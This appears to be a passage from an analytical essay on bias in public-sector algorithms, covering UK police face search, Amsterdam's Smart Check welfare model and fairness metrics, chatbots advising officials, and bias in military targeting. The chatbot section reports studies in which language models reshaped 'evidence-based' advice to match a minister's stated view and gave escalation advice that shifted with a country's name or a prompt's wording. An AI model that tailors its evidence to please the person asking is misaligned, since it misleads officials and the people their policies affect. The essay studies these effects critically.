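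The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the program, which is made by Cognitec. The researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. In one set of searches, the database included the volunteer's own photograph, so the program should have found it. In the other set, that photograph was absent, so every candidate that scored above the threshold was a false match.

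| Group | False match at threshold 0.8 | False match at threshold 0.7 | Right person found at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the program returned a false match about 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. At 0.9 it returned no false matches, but it failed to find 13 per cent of Black volunteers, 9 per cent of white volunteers and 2 per cent of Asian volunteers. At 0.85 it nearly avoided both problems. It found 97.4 per cent of the volunteers and returned false matches in 0.2 per cent of searches, too few for the differences between groups to be statistically significant. The test used clear photographs, and the best threshold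 for blurred camera footage may differ.

The test measured the gaps but not their causes. A common cause in face recognition is that developers trained the program on fewer faces from some groups. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec responded that the police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and that the upgrades had greatly reduced bias. If that is right, part of the bias persisted because nobody had updated the software.

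A false match mainly threatens people in the database who resemble the person in the picture. How often each group is falsely matched depends on whom the police search for as well as on the program. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.7, if searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would be about 1 per cent of the people searched for but 9 per cent of the top-ranked false matches. If police searched for all six groups equally often, Black women's share of those false matches would be 37 per cent. A change in whose pictures officers submit can therefore matter more than a flaw in the program.

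### What the police did about the results

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month after making it.

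Some of the matches lost at the higher threshold must have been false, because at a low threshold the program often returns somebody even when the wanted person is not in the database. At 0.7 it did so in about a third of such searches. We can't tell whether the higher threshold hampered investigations without knowing how many of the lost matches had led to the right person, and the council's documents, as Wilding and Boffey report them, give only the total.

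The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office published the results that December. It asked the police inspectorate to investigate and announced that it had bought a new algorithm from Idemia, while the police reissued their training and guidance. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the new algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on the algorithm's own scale. At a threshold of 2,010, false matches were more common for people in their twenties (8.2 per cent) than for those over 41 (2.8 per cent). At 7,727, the algorithm found 95.3 per cent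 of Black men but only 90.2 per cent of Black women.

Fairness will therefore depend on the setting, as it did with the old program. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the settings will be based on the evidence, but that the police can change them later as a matter of operational policy. Forces that want more leads could ask for a lower threshold again.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries before an arrest. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action. These findings weaken the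 Home Office's main defence, which was that human checks protect against the algorithm's bias.

Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. This creates its own feedback loop, since an old arrest keeps exposing a person to false matches, and a wrongful arrest can add a new photograph to the database. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but at least one is now public. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police held the software engineer Alvi Choudhury for nearly ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited, after the software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

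British law already requires forces to look for such bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty because it had never tried to make sure that its live face-recognition software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. Essex Police later paused its live cameras after a study found that they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than others (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The inspectors nevertheless found no comprehensive law on the technology. A week before their report, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

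### Chatbots that advise officials

A chatbot's advice on policy can affect everyone the policy covers, whereas a fraud score or a face match concerns one person at a time. Bias can enter that advice through the text the model learned from, later training that rewards answers people like, and the official's own question. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a 2026 study by the European research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, concentrates on how the official's question affects the advice. Some government guidance advises officials to add context to a prompt, such as which minister will read the answer, and the study tested the effect of doing so.

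In one test, a model drafted replies to two emails about regulating AI, both of which asked for an evidence-based answer. It wrote that the evidence favoured strong regulation in the reply for the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left German politician, and caution about sweeping regulation in the reply for the office of Friedrich Merz, a conservative. It gave "medium" confidence both times. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also stated opposite opinions, so the model may have echoed those opinions regardless of the name. Either way, an official would get her minister's view back, presented as if the evidence supported it.

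In another test, a model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power. It gave the argument 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model explained that the foundation was unlikely to take such a position. Doubting the attribution is reasonable, but that doubt has no bearing on the argument's strength, and many people would find a case for nuclear power more persuasive coming from an opponent.

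AlgorithmWatch presents these as small-scale examples. Similar changes of wording sometimes had no effect, and the article doesn't give the model versions or the rate at which verdicts flipped. The examples show that the problem can occur in the kind of prompt an official might write, but there is little evidence about the prompts officials actually write. Germany's digital minister told a newspaper that he often uses chatbots for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts, yet his ministry said in response to a freedom-of-information request that he had not used them in his official role.

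*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written foreign policy scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models showed some bias by country, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A planner who used such a model to predict an opponent's next move might expect more restraint from Russia than from Britain only because of the country named in the prompt.

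A prompt's wording alone can have a similar effect. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for advice in a simulated crisis. For most of the models, rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did. The recommended courses of action sometimes had almost nothing in common. The inconsistency remained when the countries' names were hidden, so prejudice about particular states does not fully explain it.

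Newer models also respond strongly to how a crisis is set up. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. A deadline can be a good reason to act differently, so this is weaker evidence of bias than a reversal caused by a synonym or a country's name. Still, an official who adds "we must decide by midnight" to a prompt may receive different strategic advice, and she will not see what the model would have advised without it.

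Newer models have followed the ones in these studies and may not share their leanings. Officials can still use the studies' method of testing, which is to change one detail in a prompt that should not matter, run each version many times, and check whether the answers differ more between versions than they do when the prompt stays the same.

### Are human decisions any less biased?

Defenders of these tools reply that officials are biased too, and that a biased program is easier to correct than a biased workforce. Engineers can rerun a model on 10,000 cases with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a caseworker. Good evidence supports this reply. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In its simulation, following the predictions could have cut the number of people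 jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent without more defendants failing to appear in court, and could also have reduced racial disparities. Amsterdam also found bias in its human screening, though its model was biased against different groups.

Other comparisons favour the simpler method. Achterhold and colleagues cite a study in which a Flemish tool for predicting long-term unemployment was more accurate than a simple rule but spread its false positives more unevenly between people of Belgian and non-Belgian origin. A national model also repeats the same error in every office, whereas caseworkers' prejudices differ, so a claimant whom one official treats unfairly may get a fairer official on appeal.

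Whether a biased tool improves on officials working alone depends on the tool, the officials and the task. To test this in a benefits office, researchers could randomly assign new claims to caseworkers who see the tool's score or to caseworkers who don't. Auditors who know neither the score nor the decision would examine a random sample of claims from both sets, including claims that nobody had flagged. For each group of claimants, the researchers would compare the two sets on the share of honest people investigated and the share of errors missed. If both shares were lower with the score for every group, the tool would be an improvement on the officials alone, however biased it looked in isolation.

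Police face search should be compared with what detectives do without it, such as circulating the picture among colleagues or appealing to the public. Those methods also produce wrong names, perhaps more often for some ethnic groups. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithm, not the officers who check its suggested matches, so the error rates it found cannot show whether a Black woman in the database is more or less likely to be wrongly identified when police use the software.

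## When does a tool count as unfair, and what did Amsterdam's tests show?

Whether a tool treats two groups alike depends on which errors an auditor counts and which people she counts them among. Amsterdam found this when it tested Smart Check, a model it began developing in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. By one common measure, the first version treated Dutch applicants worse than non-Dutch ones, but by three other measures it treated non-Dutch applicants worse.

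The figures come from Lighthouse Reports' audit, described in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Data protection law barred the city from releasing individual records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Such access is unusual, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of deployed government systems are still comparatively few.

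### Several ways to compare two groups

An application either needs investigation or is in order, and the model either flags it or lets it pass. The percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the first model imply these counts for every 10,000 applicants in each group:

| Outcome | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, needed investigation (TP, true positive) | 2,088 | 3,536 |
| Flagged, in order (FP, false positive) | 1,370 | 1,768 |
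| Not flagged, needed investigation (FN, false negative) | 2,614 | 2,435 |
| Not flagged, in order (TN, true negative) | 3,928 | 2,261 |

Each measure divides some of these counts by others.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
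| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 44.4% | 59.2% |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 47.0% | 59.7% |

When the model flagged an applicant, it was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch than if they were not. But it flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, including 44 per cent of those whose applications were in order, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. Both findings can be true because the false discovery rate covers only people the model flagged, while the false positive rate covers only people whose applications were in order.

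The model also detected more of the non-Dutch applications that needed investigation. It is debatable whether that put non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage, because an applicant whose mistake goes unnoticed avoids an investigation but may later have to repay money she has already spent.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that needless investigations would fall evenly on each group. Officials thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people. An investigation is a considerable burden, since investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be delayed in the meantime.

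The city's measure has a weakness, however, because it divides the wrong flags by the whole group, including people whose applications did need investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 per cent of each group, the city would have called it fair. But only 40 in 100 non-Dutch applications in these data were in order, compared with 53 in 100 Dutch ones, so among people with nothing to correct, the model would have wrongly flagged 35 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent of Dutch ones.

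The false positive rate avoids that problem, but it has critics too. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) analyzed risk scores for American defendants and found that false positive rates for Black and white people became equal once the scores for Black people were barely better than random. An agency could therefore pass this test by making its tool worse for one group.

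*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice of fairness measure on the decision the tool supports. If a screening test only triggers a second look, equal rates of missed cases across groups may matter most. If a court uses a score to detain people, equal false positive rates matter more, because each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. Smart Check falls somewhere between the two, since it triggered only a second look, but that could involve an investigator visiting someone's home.

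### Why the measures conflict

Let *b* be a group's base rate, *d* the tool's detection rate and *f* its false positive rate. Let *v* be its precision, the share of flagged people who did need investigation, which is one minus the false discovery rate. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *d* × *b* × *N* and wrongly flags *f* × (1 − *b*) × *N*. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones must also equal (1 − *v*) / *v*. If precision is two-thirds, for example, there is one wrong flag for every two right ones. Therefore

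*f* × (1 − *b*) / (*d* × *b*) = (1 − *v*) / *v*,

which rearranges to

*f* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *d*.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out this identity, which holds for any tool that sorts people into flagged and not flagged. Amsterdam's figures fit it:

| | *b* / (1 − *b*) | (1 − *v*) / *v* | *d* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.888 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 0.259 |
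| Non-Dutch | 1.482 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.439 |

The match confirms only the algebra, because the base rates and detection rates in the table come from the same published percentages. But the identity also helps explain why the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants was 1.7 times the Dutch rate. Their higher base rate alone would have made it 1.67 times as high. The model's higher detection rate for them multiplied it by another 1.33, and its higher precision multiplied it by 0.76, so those two effects nearly cancelled out.

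Most of the gap therefore came from the difference in base rates, though biased labels may explain part of that difference. The base rates are far higher than in ordinary practice, where caseworkers sent only about 7 per cent of cases for investigation.

### What the impossibility result rules out

Chouldechova examined a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, which came from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants. Even if precision and detection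 rates had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

The identity implies that if two groups have different base rates, and a tool flags some people correctly and others wrongly, its precision, false positive rate and detection rate cannot all be equal across the groups. A tool that never flagged anyone wrongly could be equal on all three measures if it missed the same share of cases in both groups.

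Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 30 per cent, 30 per cent have the property that the tool looks for, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the property have the same average score in both groups.
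- Balance for the positive class: people with the property have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people without the property and *y* the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

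(1 − *b*) × *x* + *b* × *y* = *b*, and therefore *x* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × (1 − *y*).

Two groups with different base rates can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means every score is exactly right. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions almost hold, base rates must be almost equal or prediction almost perfect. They point out that this applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms, so a city cannot avoid the conflict by giving the decisions back to caseworkers.

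The result still allows every gap to shrink at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstate it when they write that reducing bias in the false positive rate will "invariably" increase bias on another measure. Suppose better data had let Amsterdam's tool detect 80 per cent of the applications that needed investigation and wrongly flag 10 per cent of those in order, in both groups. With the same base rates as before, every gap would shrink.

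| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch (percentage points) | First model | More accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 8.9 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 0 |

Some measures can also be equal together without better data. If a tool flags 40 per cent of each group and 35 per cent of the flags in each group are wrong, the groups have the same share flagged, false discovery rate and false positive share. Their detection rates and false positive rates must then differ. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes another possible combination, in which detection rates and precision are equal but false positive rates differ. An agency has to decide which gap it can justify to the people affected, and it should look for better information before accepting any of them.

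### Building Smart Check

Amsterdam had reason to be careful after the childcare benefits scandal. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed less to catch fraudsters than to keep people from receiving money they would have to repay. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that the city expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. It hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated.

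The model used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The training data came from about 3,400 earlier investigations. The model therefore learned from people who had already attracted suspicion, but it would have to score every applicant. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

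The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council's criticism led the developers to remove age and other inputs. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project. It argued that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using everyone's data to find them was disproportionate.

### The trial without consequences

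The city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, and their findings had no effect on the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

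Officials then tested their caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In the standard method, as Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe it, each case gets the weight

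expected share / observed share,

where the observed share is how common that combination of group and label is in the data, and the expected share is how common it would be if group and label were unrelated. Suppose the data contain 500 Western and 500 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 200 of the Western applicants and 300 of the non-Western ones. If group and label were unrelated, each group would have 250. The 200 Western cases therefore each count as 1.25 and the 300 non-Western cases as 0.83. The weights for applications in order change the opposite way, and the model then learns from data in which both groups appear to have a base rate of 50 per cent.

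After Amsterdam shifted its weights in these directions, the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap also grew. The city did not notice because it had not checked for differences by parenthood.

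Ionescu and colleagues reproduced this kind of hidden drawback in 3,000 simulated datasets in which one group truly had a higher base rate. When that group was a minority, the model missed 36.8 per cent of its cases after reweighting, up from 30.7 per cent. About three-quarters of the improvement in equality came from this deterioration, and the rest came from better results for the other group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so it did not reveal the shift. Their main concern is medicine, where a missed case can mean a missed treatment. In a fraud check, by contrast, people may welcome being flagged less often.

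A researcher named Goedhart had earlier studied fairness methods at the City of Amsterdam, finishing in October 2020. According to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office CBS, Goedhart concluded that these methods "don't always deliver on their promises" and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

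Internal tests showed a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the same entry, the city promised training and work instructions to counter automation bias, and said that several employees would examine a flagged application before anyone decided on it.

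### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says Smart Check screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023, though the city says the pilot started in April. Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'.

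*Slimme Check* (2024), published on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The figures from Lighthouse Reports deserve more weight because the journalists published their data and code, while the city's page gives no numbers. But the journalists' audit is also limited, because officials who reran parts of the analysis could not fully reproduce the city's earlier results, and the journalists could not inspect the individual records to find out why.

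In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why did the bias reverse?

The threshold explains the extra investigations better than it explains the reversal. A threshold that suits data in which half the cases need investigation will flag too many people when few do. Suppose 5 per cent of Dutch applicants needed investigation, and the first model kept the detection rate and false positive rate it had for them in testing. It would have flagged about 27 per cent of them, and more than nine in ten of those flags would have been wrong. The pilot did not go that badly, but Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city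 could easily have raised it. Raising it might also have changed the gap between groups, as it did in police face search, but nobody has published the pilot's results at other thresholds.

The reversal could have happened because the people who applied in the summer of 2023 differed from those in the trial, for example in their assets or how often they had moved, in ways that raised the scores of Dutch applicants and women. Officials may also have judged the flags differently. Investigators in the trial knew that their findings had no consequences, but in the pilot they were handling live cases and may have been more willing to clear some people than others.

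Reweighting could also have overcorrected. In one simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, missed almost the same share of cases in both groups before reweighting. Afterwards, the gap was 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction. The same could happen in a city if the old training data was more biased than the data on new applicants. This explanation fits nationality better than sex, because Amsterdam reweighted only by nationality. However, reweighting can also affect other groups indirectly, as it did with parents.

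Running the original model on the pilot applications would help separate these causes. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants, the applicants or the judgements had changed. If it still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, the reweighting was probably responsible. The city gave Lighthouse Reports totals for both versions of the model and for all three data sets, so this comparison may already be possible. However, the city may not know the right answer for people nobody investigated.

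The gap could plausibly be due to chance too, since 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing error rates. Suppose there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 49 wrong flags instead of 40, and a difference at least that large would appear about a third of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the same relative gap would mean 195 wrong flags instead of 160, and chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 3 per cent of the time. The city also compared several characteristics, which made at least one chance gap more likely. It was therefore reasonable for the city to call the bias analysis inconclusive, though chance would not explain why the model flagged too many people overall.

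### Did the testing work, or was the idea wrong?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. On this view, the process was working because the city published what it was doing, found a problem after a few months and stopped before the tool reached most applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, added that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked Guo and colleagues why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

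The record supports only part of this defence. The trial without consequences revealed the first model's bias, but the reweighted model passed its tests and then failed with real applicants, some of whom were investigated unnecessarily as a result. The city could have run the model alongside the caseworkers for a few months without acting on its scores, while experts checked a random sample of all applications. That could have revealed the same problems without anyone being investigated because of a score. Accounts differ on how close the pilot came to this. Guo and colleagues write that a person reviewed each application at the same time, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, which left the city with nothing to compare it with.

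Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, thought the city should never have run the pilot. He warned that balancing errors between migrants and non-migrants would not protect migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also argued that a government should not judge citizens' future behaviour from data about the past. More tests could address his concern about smaller groups, at least those large enough to measure, but his objection to prediction would stand even if every error rate were equal.

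Campaigners have since taken up that objection at the national level. According to van Trigt's *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering* (2026), Amnesty wants the law to ban governments from using risk-profiling algorithms, and public bodies to stop using them in the meantime. Bits of Freedom's *Open Kaart Overheid* (2026) calls on the Dutch government to end discriminatory algorithms and digital exclusion. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that published El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues' *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), would allow profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strictly defined conditions and if the systems ignore protected characteristics such as gender.

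A fair screening tool may still be possible, since Amsterdam tested only one model, with a badly placed threshold, in a short pilot. But the case for continuing was weak, because a tool that finds errors no more reliably than caseworkers do gives applicants little benefit to offset the risk of a new bias. The low rate of fraud, 3 per cent of applications by the Participation Council's figure, also limits what any such tool could achieve, because even a small false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. With a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a detection rate of 80 per cent, a tool would wrongly flag about 485 of 10,000 applicants to find 240 frauds.

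De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. This tool could also be biased, but the people it wrongly flagged would receive an unnecessary letter about benefits rather than a visit from an investigator.

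## What does bias mean in a military system?

Bias can lead a welfare tool to wrongly flag an honest applicant, who may then have to show an investigator her bank statements, or a targeting tool to wrongly flag a civilian, whom soldiers may then kill. In debates about weapons, the word also has a neutral sense, which *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) describes as any lean towards some characteristic, environment or behaviour. A weapon programmed to find one type of enemy tank is biased in this sense, as its makers intended.

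*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses a narrower definition of bias because states that raise the subject are worried about unfairness. It defines a system as biased if it unintentionally leans towards or against certain people in a systemic and unfair way. SIPRI drew on earlier research, five interviews and a workshop in which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, so its examples show how bias could cause harm but not how often it does.

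The word "unintentionally" excludes deliberate bias. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, Acheson (2025), who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, warned that someone could deliberately program a system to target people with particular identity markers.

### How bias enters targeting software

Training data reflect the society that produced them. If the internet has more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, a model trained on those pictures may be more likely to identify Black people as threats. Developers also add their own assumptions when they choose proxies. Many fighters wear no uniform, so a developer might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy. But Bruun and Bo, two SIPRI researchers, point out that migrant workers often use these cards too.

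Bias can also develop during a war. According to SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities in a population can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict, so a model trained on pre-war data may become less accurate for a growing group. A system that learns from its users may also copy their habits. If an analyst more readily approves suspects from one ethnic group, the system may start to suggest more people from that group.

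These biases can make civilians look like threats, or they can hide civilians who are near a target. SIPRI's examples include both:

| Trait | Civilians look like threats | Civilians go unseen, or the tool underestimates the harm to them |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and age | Young men out hunting resemble an armed group | A model of weapon effects treats the male body as typical and misjudges the harm to pregnant women or children |
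| Ethnicity, culture and income | A religious gathering resembles enemy activity | A count that relies on phone signals misses people without phones |
| Disability | A person who shouts, or does not respond, seems hostile | A detector trained without pictures of wheelchairs misses people who use them |

### Men of fighting age

Armed forces treated young men as suspects long before they had AI. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. Acheson links this assumption to American "signature strikes", drone attacks on people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, although the attackers knew little about who these people were.

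Software can make this assumption look like evidence. If analysts recorded the men killed in earlier strikes as militants without finding out who they were, a model trained on those records would learn to classify similar men as militants. A later check may not catch the error. Lavender's users reportedly checked mainly that a target was male, and every civilian man on the list would pass that check.

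### Three duties in the law of war

No rule in the law of war mentions bias, but SIPRI explains how biased output could lead armed forces to breach three existing duties.

The duty of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. They may not attack fighters who have surrendered or are wounded, but they may attack civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers could breach this duty if a tool mistakes a civilian for a fighter and they attack him. A SIPRI workshop considered an armed drone that held its fire when it detected hands raised above a head. Participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures, and that surrender is too rare for most datasets to contain many examples. They broadly agreed that a weapon unable to recognise local ways of surrendering could not lawfully be used to attack people.

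Experts disagree about how specific a target profile must be. Some told SIPRI that general profiles conflict with the duty to judge each person in context, while others said the law gives armed forces broad discretion. SIPRI concludes that an unreasonable criterion falls outside that discretion if it causes foreseeable, systematic errors. An army that knows migrant workers use prepaid phones would therefore struggle to defend a profile that relies on prepaid phone use.

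Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A tool that overlooks civilians makes the expected harm look smaller. Suppose it detects 40 phones near a target and reports 40 civilians, although half the people there have no phone. The commander then weighs the military advantage against possible harm to 40 civilians when 80 are present. Whether the attack breaches the rule depends on what a reasonable commander could have foreseen, so it matters whether the commander had been told that the tool counts phones.

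The duty to take precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Of an army's legal duties, this may be the one that biased output most easily leads it to breach, because SIPRI says that negligence can be enough. An army could breach it by leaving a minority out of its data, or by acting on a recommendation without considering that the tool might be biased.

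What counts as feasible may change as armed forces work faster. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn that if rapid targeting becomes normal, officers may come to see shorter checks as reasonable. They also argue that, given reported warnings about old records, commanders should have known of the risk before the strike on Minab.

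### Why most of the people flagged may be civilians

A tool can have a low error rate and still produce a list made up mostly of civilians. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 adults in an area, or 2 per cent, are fighters. A tool finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 98,000 civilians. It flags 1,800 fighters and 4,900 civilians, so 73 per cent of the people flagged are civilians. Yet the tool classifies about 95 per cent of all adults correctly, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure.

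This result comes from the low base rate, with 49 civilians for every fighter. For civilians to make up only 10 per cent of the list, the tool could wrongly flag at most 200 of them, or about one in 490.

Now suppose 20,000 of the adults live in a district where many people use prepaid phones. The tool's false positive rate there is 15 per cent, although the share of fighters is the same everywhere.

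| | This district | Other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Fighters flagged | 360 | 1,440 |
| Civilians flagged | 2,940 | 3,920 |
| Civilians as a share of people flagged | 89% | 73% |

The district has a fifth of the area's civilians but 43 per cent of those wrongly flagged. An officer who sees the same red mark beside every name cannot tell that a flag from this district is weaker evidence.

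Keeping only the names that a second source also flags would improve the list, but less so in this district. If that source had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, civilians would make up 13 per cent of the remaining names in the other districts and 58 per cent in this one. The list would improve much less if both sources relied on the same phone data.

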